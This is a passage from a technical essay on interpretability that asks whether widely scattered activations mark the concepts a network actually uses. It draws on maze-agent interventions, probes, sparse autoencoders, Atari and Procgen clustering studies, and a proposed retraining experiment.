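Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared networks by which inputs produced similar activations. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. Activations may therefore be arranged similarly in two game-playing networks that share only the features that are easiest to compute, and differently in two that solve the same problem.

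## Does a wider spread mean a larger effect on behaviour?

Although rescaling can change a concept's spread without changing the output, spread might still be a useful guide to importance in networks that nobody has rescaled. That depends on whether the activations vary mostly in directions that the later layers respond to. A plot of one layer doesn't show this, so researchers have to look at the later layers' weights, or change activations in the running network and measure the effect on the output.

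### Variation times sensitivity

Let z be one number that the network outputs, such as its score for moving right. Let g be the gradient of z at some layer, which lists how fast z changes as each activation changes. If the activations move by a small step δ, then:

change in z ≈ g · δ

For a direction u of length 1, the sensitivity of the output is s = g · u. If the activations vary along u with standard deviation σ, independently of other directions, they make z vary with a standard deviation of about:

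effect = σ × |s|

Two invented directions show how far variation and effect can diverge:

| | Standard deviation | Sensitivity | Effect on output | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Direction B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1% |

PCA would rank direction A first, and a concept whose points differed along A would look very scattered, even though all the variation in the output comes from direction B.

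If A and B had a correlation of 0.8, a point's position along A would predict 64% of the variance in the output, but changing A alone would still not affect the output. Someone who only observes the network can't distinguish this from a real effect, which is the main reason for intervening.

Rescaling a channel doesn't affect the product, because it multiplies σ and divides s by the same factor.

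A wide spread allows a large effect on behaviour but doesn't imply one, because spread only sets an upper limit. If a concept's points have spread V and the gradient has length G, the variation among those points can make z vary with a standard deviation of at most G × √V. It reaches that limit only if the points vary only along the gradient. If they vary equally in 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is G × √(V/64), an eighth of the limit.

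A narrow spread doesn't imply a small effect either, because a network can respond to the presence of a concept rather than to differences among its points. Moving a concept's points to the overall mean M changes z by about g · (M − m) on average, which depends on the offset M − m rather than the spread. A compact concept far from M could therefore have a large effect on the network's behaviour.

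In a convolutional layer, the gradient also differs from one location to another, so identical pixel vectors can have different effects on the output.

### Replacing the cheese channels

Mini and colleagues found their 11 cheese-tracking channels by moving the cheese and looking for channels about halfway through the network whose high values moved with it. That alone doesn't show that the channels affect behaviour, since later layers might not use them.

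To check, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with the values from a run on a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the network should act as if the cheese had moved.

They tried this on 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry other information.

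A second test covered every free square in 30 mazes and included a control with 11 other channels. The figures are average changes in the action probabilities:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. Even for those, 70% of the change remained when the cheese was in the same place, and the researchers considered the result somewhat weak. They also note that averaging over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few squares, which would fit the 40% they found where the routes divide.

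### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768. They set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path to each target square:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t moves along the path. In 13×13 mazes, changing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one value in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. Between these two scores, the chance of following a ten-step path exactly roughly doubles, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

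Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The mouse was also harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

Channels that look alike can have different effects. Channels 55, 88 and 42 all track the cheese. Raising one value in channel 88 redirected the mouse much as it did in channel 55, but Mini and colleagues found that channel 42 had a very different effect, apparently limited to certain parts of the maze. Looking at where the channels were active would not have revealed this difference.

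Some of the variation within channel 55 seems to have little effect. Away from the cheese, its values are negative and uneven. The next group of layers begins with a ReLU, which sets them to zero, although they can still reach later layers through a connection that skips the group. When the researchers smoothed out the negative values, they could redirect the mouse about as well as before.

### A channel that pushes the mouse up

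The student project linked channel 121 in the last convolutional layer to upward paths and also intervened on it. In mazes like those used in training, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up when the channel's total activation was above 30. That link weakened when the cheese was outside its training region. The mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the total was above 30 at the square where the routes divide, and it usually missed the cheese.

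The student then set the whole channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of these mazes, compared with 40% for the unmodified network.

The intervention shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, including in mazes where that is a mistake. Someone who had only observed the channel could reasonably have called it a detector for cheese that lies up the path.

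### Information that every layer keeps

Another project on the same network trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. The dataset covered all positions of mouse and cheese in an empty 15×15 maze, and half of the examples had no cheese. The probes detected the cheese perfectly in most layers and with 90% accuracy at the layer that chooses the action.

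The cheese affected behaviour much less widely. Adding it to the image changed the preferred moves nearby but hardly changed them in distant parts of the maze. The project also moved the mouse diagonally away from cheese in a corner and compared the activations with and without the cheese. In the later layers, the difference shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away. In the earlier layers, the difference stayed almost the same at every distance.

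The probes' accuracy isn't surprising, because the cheese is visible in the input image. A successful probe in a later layer shows that the information is still there, but not that the network uses it. The number of activations the probe needed did change between layers, from more than 100 at the first layer tested after the input to only one at the layer where Mini and colleagues found their 11 channels. All of these results come from mazes without walls, which the network wasn't trained on.

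Even a perfect probe may point in a different direction from the one that changes a feature. Suppose two independent features, t and f, produce the activations of a two-channel layer:

h = t × (1, 0) + f × (1, 1)

Subtracting the second channel from the first gives t exactly, so the best probe for t has weights (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises t by 2 and lowers f by 1. To change t alone, a researcher has to add a multiple of (1, 0).

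None of these experiments measured the spread of the mouse's pixels. They deal with the cheese or the direction of movement, and the interventions were all in the middle of the network or later, so they don't show whether the scatter in the first layer affects what the mouse does.

### Patterns in the data that the network doesn't use

Some interpretability researchers doubt that analysing one layer's activations in isolation can reveal the features a network computes with. They argue that it instead finds features of the activations, many of which come from the data.

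One example is a network with two inputs, x and y, whose values always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats x and y as unrelated, but its activations still follow a transformed version of the curve. A researcher who found this shape might think the network used it.

Networks also create variation that they don't use. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x by outputting h₁ + h₂, where:

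h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the hidden activations vary in two perpendicular directions:

| Direction | What it follows | Variance | Share of variance | Sensitivity of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | The size of x | 1/24 | 20% | √2 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | x, including its sign | 1/6 | 80% | 0 |

The network needs both units, but four fifths of their variance lies in a direction that has no effect on the output. PCA would rank that direction first.

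A third example concerns how to divide up the activations. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A sparse autoencoder would probably give each of the four its own latent, because then only one latent has to be active at a time. Later layers might instead use colour and shape separately. The same problem arises in the maze, where the first layer has a cluster for each view of each type of corner, but later layers may respond separately to the vertical and horizontal edges that make up a corner.

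Other researchers have replied that these problems are less serious than they sound. If a latent for red squares and a latent for red circles both affect a later layer, adding up their effects gives the effect of red. A description can therefore be useful even if it doesn't match the divisions the network uses. The critics answer that the same argument would justify using the raw channels, which describe the activations perfectly but still need to be interpreted.

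Another reply is that researchers can test any proposed feature by changing it and looking at the output. The critics agree that this gives some evidence, but the test also uses information from outside the layer, as they recommend. Studying weights alone wouldn't be enough either, because a classifier's weights may show that it separates A from B without showing what A and B are.

The critics accept that they haven't proved that analysing activations must fail, but their examples are enough to show that a wider spread need not mean a larger effect on behaviour. The replies defend clusters and latents as descriptions of what a layer represents, but none gives a reason to expect the most widely spread features to be the most important.

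### A good fit without evidence of function

A method can describe activations accurately without showing anything about what the network uses. In an informal experiment, a researcher applied k-means to two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 activations per layer for each word or part of a word. The researcher replaced each set of activations with the centre of its cluster. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, the centres accounted for 72–87% of the variance.

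This was similar to the result for basic sparse autoencoders, though better ones scored well above that. Another researcher, using GPT-2 and 3,072 clusters, found that k-means explained about 87% of the variance and an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained 95%. The original experiment's first figures were as high as 90% because they used a different definition of explained variance. The researcher who ran it corrected them after readers questioned the calculation.

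Fit improves with the number of clusters whatever the data look like, and reaches 100% when every point has its own cluster. The researcher also tried random data and got a fit of roughly 70–85%, but hadn't checked the code for that test. If the figure is right, activations with no learned structure could produce nearly the same fit.

The maze is an example that doesn't depend on this experiment. With flat colours, its walls and floor have only 42 different patches away from the image border, so 42 clusters can account for all the variance among their points. This holds whether the first layer is trained or random, and whether or not the rest of the network uses its output.

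### Choosing features by their effect on the output

An autoencoder can take the later layers into account during its own training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared two ways of training one on GPT-2 small, a language model. (This is a different Braun from the one who arranged activations into elephants.)

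The usual method minimises the error in reconstructing the activations. The end-to-end method puts the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real activations and minimises the change in the model's predictions:

standard loss = squared error in the activations + sparsity penalty

end-to-end loss = KL divergence between the two sets of predictions + sparsity penalty

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The language model's weights stay fixed.

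In the earlier table, leaving out direction A would add 100 to the squared error in the activations but nothing to the squared error in the output. Leaving out direction B would add only 1 to the activation error but 4 to the output error. A standard autoencoder would therefore use its latents on A before B, and an end-to-end one would do the reverse.

Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 46,080 latents on activations from the middle of the model. A third type also had to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values. The table compares one autoencoder of each type, chosen so that they harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

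| Type of autoencoder | Latents active at a time | Latents in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Many of its latents must therefore describe variation that makes little difference to those predictions. This variation may include the differences between phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "issued by", for which the standard autoencoder had separate latents. The third type of autoencoder had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts.

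The same study contains a real case that resembles direction A. At a later layer, the researchers took the direction with the largest variance and replaced each text's component along it with the component from a different text. They did this at every position except the first. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other top 30 directions.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because it leaves out the first position in each text, where extreme values account for the largest part of the variance along that direction. The result shows that the remaining variation has little effect, but not whether the first position's extreme values have an effect. For the autoencoder that also matched later layers, the correlation between reconstructed and true values was 0.996 at the first position and only 0.262 elsewhere.

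Selecting features for their effect on the output isn't enough to show that the network normally uses them. The purely end-to-end autoencoder preserved the predictions but considerably changed the activations in later layers, so the model may have reached similar answers through different computations. Retraining it from another random start also produced quite different latents. The third type largely avoided both problems.

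### Important for which task?

Sensitivity depends on the output a researcher measures, so the same activations can matter for one task and be irrelevant to another. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. It used a sparse autoencoder to divide the network's activations into 32,000 concepts, then examined which concepts linear probes relied on for three tasks.

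Probes that named the object in an image used a wide range of concepts. Probes that divided an image into regions used a smaller group of concepts, many of them active along the outlines of objects. Probes that estimated distance used concepts linked to perspective, shadows and changes in texture. These groups of concepts often overlapped very little.

The variation in the activations was the same for every task, and only the probes' weights differed, so no single ranking of the concepts by spread could match their importance for all three. But the researchers added the probes after the network was trained, so these tasks could not have shaped its activations. Training a network for one task, as in the maze, might still widen the spread of the features that task needs.

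Fel and colleagues also found concepts that were active only when a particular object was in the image, and then everywhere except on the object. For each kind of object in a standard image collection, one of the two main concepts behaved this way. This is a problem for anyone who labels points by their location, because in the deeper layers of the maze network, a point at a floor pixel may carry information about the mouse, and a point at the mouse may carry information about the walls. In the first layer, a point can carry information only about what is within a 3×3 patch.

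### When interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs when it runs normally. Suppose two channels always have equal values, and the output is:

z = h₁ + 10 × |h₁ − h₂|

In normal use, the second term is always zero. If an image raises both channels by 1, z rises by 1. If a researcher raises only h₁ by 1, z rises by 11. The intervention measures a real sensitivity, but one that is irrelevant in normal use because the activations never vary in that direction. With direction A, a plot can lead to the opposite mistake, because the variation is large but the sensitivity is zero.

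The maze experiments have versions of this problem. When Mini and colleagues added random numbers to the activations, about as large as the cheese's effect on them, the mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent. A large effect from an arbitrary change may therefore show only that the change disrupted the network. Setting a channel to zero can also be an extreme change. In the student project, one channel's total activation usually ranged from about 20 to 55, so zero was well outside its normal range.

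Replacing activations with values from another maze avoids extreme values but can still create impossible combinations, such as cheese channels from one maze with wall channels from another. This may explain some of the changes in behaviour when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

The effect of a large change can also differ from what the gradient predicts. To first order, adding a vector to the activations and subtracting it should have opposite effects. In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's effect on the activations made moves towards the cheese much less probable, but adding it a second time made no difference. They suggest that the network was already detecting the cheese, so a stronger signal changed nothing. A researcher who tried only addition might have concluded that these activations were unimportant.

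Redundancy can also hide a channel's importance. If ten channels carry the same signal and any one of them is enough, removing any single channel will change nothing, so all ten will look useless. Setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the cheese's influence on behaviour, presumably because other channels also carried the cheese's position.

To test whether the mouse's spread affects behaviour, researchers could change the spread without removing the mouse. They could replace each of the 20 first-layer points whose patches overlap the mouse with the mean of all 20, which would reduce the spread to zero and leave the offset unchanged. For comparison, they could replace the same points with those the layer would produce if floor covered the mouse.

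If the second change altered the mouse's moves but averaging the points did not, the moves would depend on the mouse's offset but not its scatter. If averaging did alter the moves, the cause could be the loss of scatter or just that 20 identical points are an unusual state for the network. Repeating the test on the cheese, and shifting the mouse points by equally large random amounts, would help to separate these two explanations.

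A gentler test would shift the mouse's colour in the image 10% of the way towards the floor's colour. This would shrink the mouse's contribution to each point by 10% and the spread due to the mouse by 19%. The network would still receive an almost normal image, but the offset would change along with the spread, so this test couldn't replace the first one.

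## Testing the explanations across mazes and games

To find out what makes the mouse's points scatter, researchers need objects that differ in only one respect, and the maze game has none. The mouse has nearly the same size, colour and surroundings in every level, and always the same role. Suppose each of these had a simple, separate effect:

log(spread) = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × contrast + b₃ × surroundings + b₄ × role

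The equation has five unknown numbers, but the maze has only three concepts to fit them to (mouse, cheese and corners). Infinitely many combinations of values fit perfectly, including some in which role has no effect and some in which it explains everything. Analysing a thousand mazes would not solve this problem, because it would only measure the same three spreads more precisely. Solving it requires other games or deliberately altered mazes.

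### Maps of Atari networks

The oldest comparisons come from Atari games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a two-dimensional map of the activations in one of their deep Q-networks, which they trained to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. Screens that looked alike were mostly close together on the map, but so were some screens that looked different and had similar expected rewards.

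They drew the map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It first turns distances in activation space into similarities:

similarity of xⱼ to xᵢ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm then gives every x a position on the map, calculates similarities among those positions with a second formula, and adjusts the positions until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. It chooses a separate scale σᵢ for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours.

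This makes t-SNE a poor tool for measuring spread. If all the distances within an isolated group grow tenfold, σᵢ also grows tenfold, the similarities stay the same, and the group looks no wider on the map. The Atari maps can therefore show which screens a network treats as similar, but not which concepts have widely scattered activations. Each point on them also stands for a whole screen, whereas Trim and Grayston's points stand for single locations.

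In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) made such maps for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA, and applied t-SNE. Then they coloured the points by properties such as the player's position or the oxygen level.

The diver in Seaquest is rather like the mouse. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and loses a life by surfacing without a rescued diver. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, yet the states with a diver formed their own clusters. So a network can separate states that call for different actions even when only a few pixels show the difference that matters. But the network had learned only part of the diver's role. It avoided fully surfacing without one, though it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies,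 and having a diver on board didn't raise its estimate of future reward.

One result from Pacman favours the appearance explanation. A bonus box is worth 100 points and an ordinary brick is worth one, but training capped every reward at 1, so the network received the same reward for both. States with a visible box still formed a cluster. Seaquest also had separate clusters for the moments when the dying submarine turns black and white, dissolves into drops and disappears, although the player's actions presumably no longer matter by then.

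In Breakout, a bug sometimes lets the ball slip past bricks that should have stopped it. These states formed their own cluster in the network's activations, which Zahavy and colleagues took as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and "not only" its pixels. That may be right, but the cluster could also reflect the pixels, since a ball above an unbroken row of bricks looks unusual.

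Comparing several games at once doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Policy Distillation* (2015) includes t-SNE maps of one network that learned ten Atari games. The games formed separate groups in the first layer, possibly just because their screens look different. In the last layer, activations seemed to vary more within each game, but t-SNE's adjustable scale makes this hard to judge.

Comparing separate networks is also difficult because their activation spaces have different axes. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) avoids this problem by mapping the Atari console's memory contents, which mean the same thing for every network that plays a given game. This mapping shows how the networks behave but leaves out their activations. Researchers can instead calculate spread within each network and then compare ratios across networks,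 such as the mouse's spread divided by the walls' spread.

### Clusters in games with changing scenery

An Atari game repeats the same scenes, so states with the same meaning usually look alike. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, used four Procgen games to separate the two: CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. Their random levels can present the same situation against different scenery. (The version published at the NeurIPS conference is *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025).)

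They added two parts to an ordinary game-playing network. The first, a small network, compresses the activations for each screen to two numbers. The second assigns the resulting point to the nearest of eight centres. The number of that centre goes back into the main network, which uses it to choose an action.

In Ninja, a character jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right. One cluster contained states in which the character was about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained states before a jump to a ledge at the same height or lower. States within a cluster could have quite different backgrounds. Fifteen people each watched clips from two of the three games and rated whether each cluster consistently showed one skill. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5.

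These clusters follow the situation more closely than clusters based on whole-image similarity would. Local appearance could still explain part of the result, since a character at the edge of a ledge looks much the same in every level. Testing an untrained network would show how much it explains, but the ratings cover only networks trained with the clustering module.

The module also affects the activations it measures. Training minimises this total:

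total loss = game loss + f × (500 × map loss + centre loss)

The factor f rises to 1 as the network's average score approaches 80% of the highest possible score. The map loss compares similarities p between the original activations with similarities q between the two-dimensional points:

map loss = −the sum of p × log q over all pairs

Even a perfect map, with q equal to p everywhere, doesn't bring this loss to zero. Four points, for example, form 12 ordered pairs. If all pairs are equally similar, the lowest possible loss is log 12, or 2.48. If the points form two tight and distant pairs, nearly all the similarity belongs to four ordered pairs, and the lowest possible loss is about log 4, or 1.39. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the original activations into clusters. Zhang and colleagues say that the module makes clusters denser and that this carries over to the original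 activations.

The network without the module, which is the closer match to the maze network, showed no clear clusters in a t-SNE map of nearly 25,000 CoinRun states. t-SNE is unreliable here too, since its maps changed considerably when the researchers altered the random seed or used half as many states.

In Ninja, the wall on the right, rather than the mushroom, put a state in the "touch the mushroom" cluster. In one episode the wall was visible and the mushroom wasn't, and the character paced back and forth on a ledge while its states stayed in that cluster. The mushroom looks like the most important object in the game because the character scores by touching it, so inferring importance from a game's rules, as Trim and Grayston did for the mouse, can pick out the wrong object.

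### How varied levels affect features

Another group trained networks on CoinRun to find out when their features become interpretable. The researchers split the activations of a middle layer into eight features per network, and two of them rated whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object. They repeated this for networks trained on different numbers of levels. The table averages two networks and both raters:

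| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

They proposed that features tend to become interpretable at a given level of abstraction only if the training data vary enough at that level, but they called this idea highly unproven. The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on.

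Interpretability and spread are different properties, but the idea suggests what to expect in the maze. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but reuses a handful of visual patterns, and the researchers thought that the low-level features were mostly memorised arrangements of colours. The maze network similarly trained on 100,000 layouts but only one picture of a mouse. Responding to grey was enough to detect the mouse, so the first layer was unlikely to learn anything general about mice. If the network is retrained with a different mouse, keeping the number and variety of levels fixed would prevent the diversity of the training data from becoming another possible cause of any change.

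### Seeing a cue and using it

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) came closer to separating frequency from importance. It trained networks to reach an invisible target in the corner of an arena. In each training episode, a shortcut was either open or blocked by a pink wall. The shortcut was open with probability p, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, so the wall was present in 90% to 20% of episodes.

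They measured how strongly each network responded to the wall by comparing each unit's activations in 50 episodes with the wall and 50 without it. Early in training, the networks that had seen the wall most often responded to it most strongly. By the end, the order had reversed. Networks that had seen the wall less often had learned to take the shortcut almost every time it was open, while networks trained with p = 0.1 took it only about half the time.

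This result favours use over exposure, and the measurement avoids one flaw in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment on rare and common features. Every network faced the same mix of test episodes, so how often the wall appeared in training didn't directly affect the calculation.

But a network that rarely sees the wall also gets more practice with the shortcut, so p changes both. The networks also moved differently in the test episodes, which changed what they saw. When Liu and Borisyuk made all the networks follow the same recorded movements, the differences between values of p shrank or disappeared in a related measure of how well activations distinguish two routes. They did not remove the wall-sensitive units to test whether the networks needed them. The response to the wall is also a difference between two averages, which is more like offset than spread.

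### Larger objects can become more important

The explanations also overlap because an object's size can change how much a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape was a clue to the correct answer, and they varied how reliable the clues were separately from the sizes of the shapes. They compared how much the network relied on each clue with how much a statistically optimal classifier would.

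When both clues were right 90% of the time, the network favoured the larger shape. If the circle was large enough, the network leaned towards it even when the square was more reliable. Backgrounds in photographs had a similar effect. Networks that classified birds did better on misleading backgrounds when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

If size worked this way in the maze, the network would rely less on the mouse because it covers few pixels. Researchers who enlarged the mouse therefore couldn't assume that its importance stayed the same, and would have to measure importance again in every retrained network. This doesn't explain the scatter, though, and the experiment measured the network's answers rather than its activations.

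Hermann and colleagues treat size and contrast as two forms of the same thing, which they call amplification. If an object changes n pixels by an amount c each, the length of the total change to the image is:

amplification = c × √n

A 3×3 object with contrast c and a single pixel with contrast 3c therefore have equal amplification, but their spread would differ in a first layer with random weights. The table gives the expected spread of all points whose patches overlap an object on plain floor. The unit is the average squared distance a point moves when one pixel changes by c.

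| Object | Contrast c | Contrast 3c |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| 3×3 pixels | 2.07 | 18.7 |

The single bright pixel has almost four times the spread of the larger, fainter object. If training made networks rely equally on both and spread depended only on reliance, this difference would disappear. The table also shows that larger objects scatter more before training, at least up to this size. If rarity caused the scatter, we would expect them to scatter less.

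### Keys whose relevance changes

Heist, another Procgen game, has objects that gain and lose relevance without changing appearance. The player collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and takes a gem. A green key looks the same before and after it becomes the next target.

When the player picks up the blue key, the green key's points in the first layer don't move if the pixels around the green key stay the same. Importance can affect first-layer points only through the weights learned over many levels, not through what matters at the moment.

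Deeper layers can contain information about the next target, as one group found in a smaller network with five convolutional layers. Simple classifiers could identify the next target with 97% accuracy from the second layer's activations, compared with 20% from the first layer's. The 20% may partly reflect a classifier that failed to fit, since single channels in the first layer detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy. However, a collected key disappears from the image and its lock can open, so a classifier could succeed by detecting which keys are left.

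The researchers then put each key and the gem in turn at the same place in the same maze. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, rather than a separate set responding to each. Keeping the place fixed rules out surroundings as the cause of these differences, but colour and role are still linked because the blue key always comes first. Training some networks with the colours in a different order would separate the two.

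Their most surprising intervention was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. In a maze without locks, the unmodified network went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 throughout the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key first in 94%.

Adding the same number everywhere in a layer moves all the points, their means and the overall mean by the same amount. Every concept keeps the same spread and offset in that layer, yet the network pursues a different object. The shift may have put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, and most of the results come from one stage of one network's training. Even so, two layers with identical spreads can lead to opposite choices, which makes it hard to read importance from a plot.

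### Networks retrained on altered mazes

Some of the networks needed for a test in the maze already exist. Langosco and colleagues varied the width of the region where the cheese could appear during training from 1 to 16 squares, and Mini and colleagues examined several networks trained with different regions. The cheese looked the same each time and appeared once per image, but a larger region made its position more informative. If every square is equally likely, the variance of the cheese's position along one side of the region is 0, 2 and about 21 for regions 1, 5 and 16 squares wide.

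If importance strengthens the first layer's response to an object, the selective gain for yellow should rise with the size of the region. The frequency and contrast explanations predict no trend. This is probably the easiest informative test to run, since it needs only the first-layer weights and a few colours. A trend would still need checking, because a larger region also places the cheese beside more varied walls.

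A limited search found no study that varied size, contrast, surroundings and role together and then measured how activations spread. The closest was a study of behaviour, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which trained over 1,000 networks on a simplified maze. It followed up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which networks learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

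Most networks went for the yellow gem, as if they had learned colour and ignored shape. But when they had to choose between a green line and the yellow gem, many went for the line. Yellow consists of red and green light, and the researchers concluded that each network had learned to find the line mainly through either the red or the green channel. The random seed partly determined which channel it used. Retraining on black backgrounds instead of textured ones also changed the networks' preferences.

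Colour channels didn't explain everything, since a network's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. Of 512 networks that differed only in their random seed, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

These results matter for measuring spread because two networks with the same task may amplify grey or yellow to different degrees, so a difference between two trained networks could be due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that shrinking the game's picture to 64×64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so anyone running an experiment on size has to draw the objects directly at the final resolution.

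### A proposed crossed experiment

The following design is a proposal. A crossed experiment combines every level of each factor with every level of the others, so no two factors always change together.

A maze of 9×9 squares, each 7×7 pixels, nearly fills a 64×64 image. An object of up to 3×3 pixels in the middle of a square then has two pixels of floor on every side. No 3×3 patch that overlaps the object reaches any farther, so the researchers control everything that can affect its first-layer points. They would vary:

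- **Size:** the mouse fills one pixel or 3×3 pixels.
- **Contrast:** its colour differs from the floor by c or by 3c.
- **Surroundings:** the two-pixel ring around it is plain floor or contains random wall-coloured pixels.
- **Role:** a decoy of the same size and contrast, with the same kind of surroundings, appears in every image but never affects movement or reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a cheese-in-the-corner game that could serve as a starting point, with mazes of fixed size and randomly placed blocks. Its walls can touch at their corners, unlike Procgen's, so it would produce more kinds of patch. The mouse and decoy should start on random free squares, because in Procgen the mouse always starts in the same corner.

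The mouse and decoy need different colours, or the network couldn't tell which one it controls. To stop colour from passing for role, half the networks should have a mouse in colour A and a decoy in colour B, and the other half the reverse. Let R₁ and R₂ be the mouse's spread divided by the decoy's in the two halves:

role ratio = √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose role doubles the spread and colour A scatters 1.5 times as much as colour B. Then R₁ is 3, R₂ is 1.33, and the role ratio is 2, because the effect of colour cancels out.

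Three factors with two levels each, two colour assignments and five seeds make 80 networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed about 40 minutes of GPU time per network on their 5×5 maze. At that rate, all 80 would take about 53 hours, and a larger maze would take longer.

### New images or new training

Changing the mouse in test images shows only how the trained network, with its weights fixed, responds to a different input. In the first layer, that response follows from the convolution formula whichever explanation is right. Tripling the contrast, for example, always multiplies the spread due to the object by nine. Only retraining with a changed mouse can show whether size, contrast or role changes the weights.

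Researchers should therefore test every network on every kind of image. These invented spreads show why:

| | Tested with small mouse | Tested with large mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with small mouse | 9 | 21 |
| Trained with large mouse | 4.5 | 10.5 |

A larger mouse in the image multiplies the spread by 2.3, and training with a larger mouse halves it. Testing each network only on the mouse size it trained with would make size seem to matter little, because the two effects nearly cancel, giving spreads of 9 and 10.5.

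Researchers should test all networks on the same set of several hundred new mazes. For each concept, they would draw the same number of points and represent every view of an object equally, since sample size and repeated views can make a small group look scattered. They would calculate spread in the full activation space and divide it by the spread of wall and floor points in the same network to account for differences in the overall size of the weights. They would treat each network as a single observation, because even ten thousand points from one network are little evidence of what another seed would produce.

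Each network also needs two untrained controls, one with its starting weights and one with random weights the same size as the trained ones. The role ratio should be close to 1 in both. If it isn't, the colours or positions aren't as well matched as intended.

Interventions would test what the networks use. Painting floor over the decoy, or moving it, should barely change the action probabilities, while moving the mouse should change them a lot. The CoinRun researchers ran a similar test with buzzsaws, which kill the player. Making the saws invisible raised the share of levels lost to them from 0.37% to 32%, but editing the weights to remove one saw-detecting feature raised that share only to 13%. The network evidently had other ways to detect a saw. Erasing an object from the image measures the object's importance, which can be much greater than that of its representation in one layer.

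### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for the first layer. All networks are tested on the same images, and spread is measured relative to walls and floor. "Frequency" means the claim that training leaves activations more scattered for objects with few pixels.

| Comparison | Frequency | Importance | Contrast and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ratio after training | 1 | Above 1 | 1 |
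| Mouse's spread after training with a large mouse instead of a small one | Narrower | Changes only if measured importance does | Same |
| Mouse's spread after training with a faint mouse instead of a bright one | Same | Wider, if training compensates for the faintness | Same |
| Mouse's spread in trained networks compared with untrained ones | Wider, mainly for small mice | Wider | Same |

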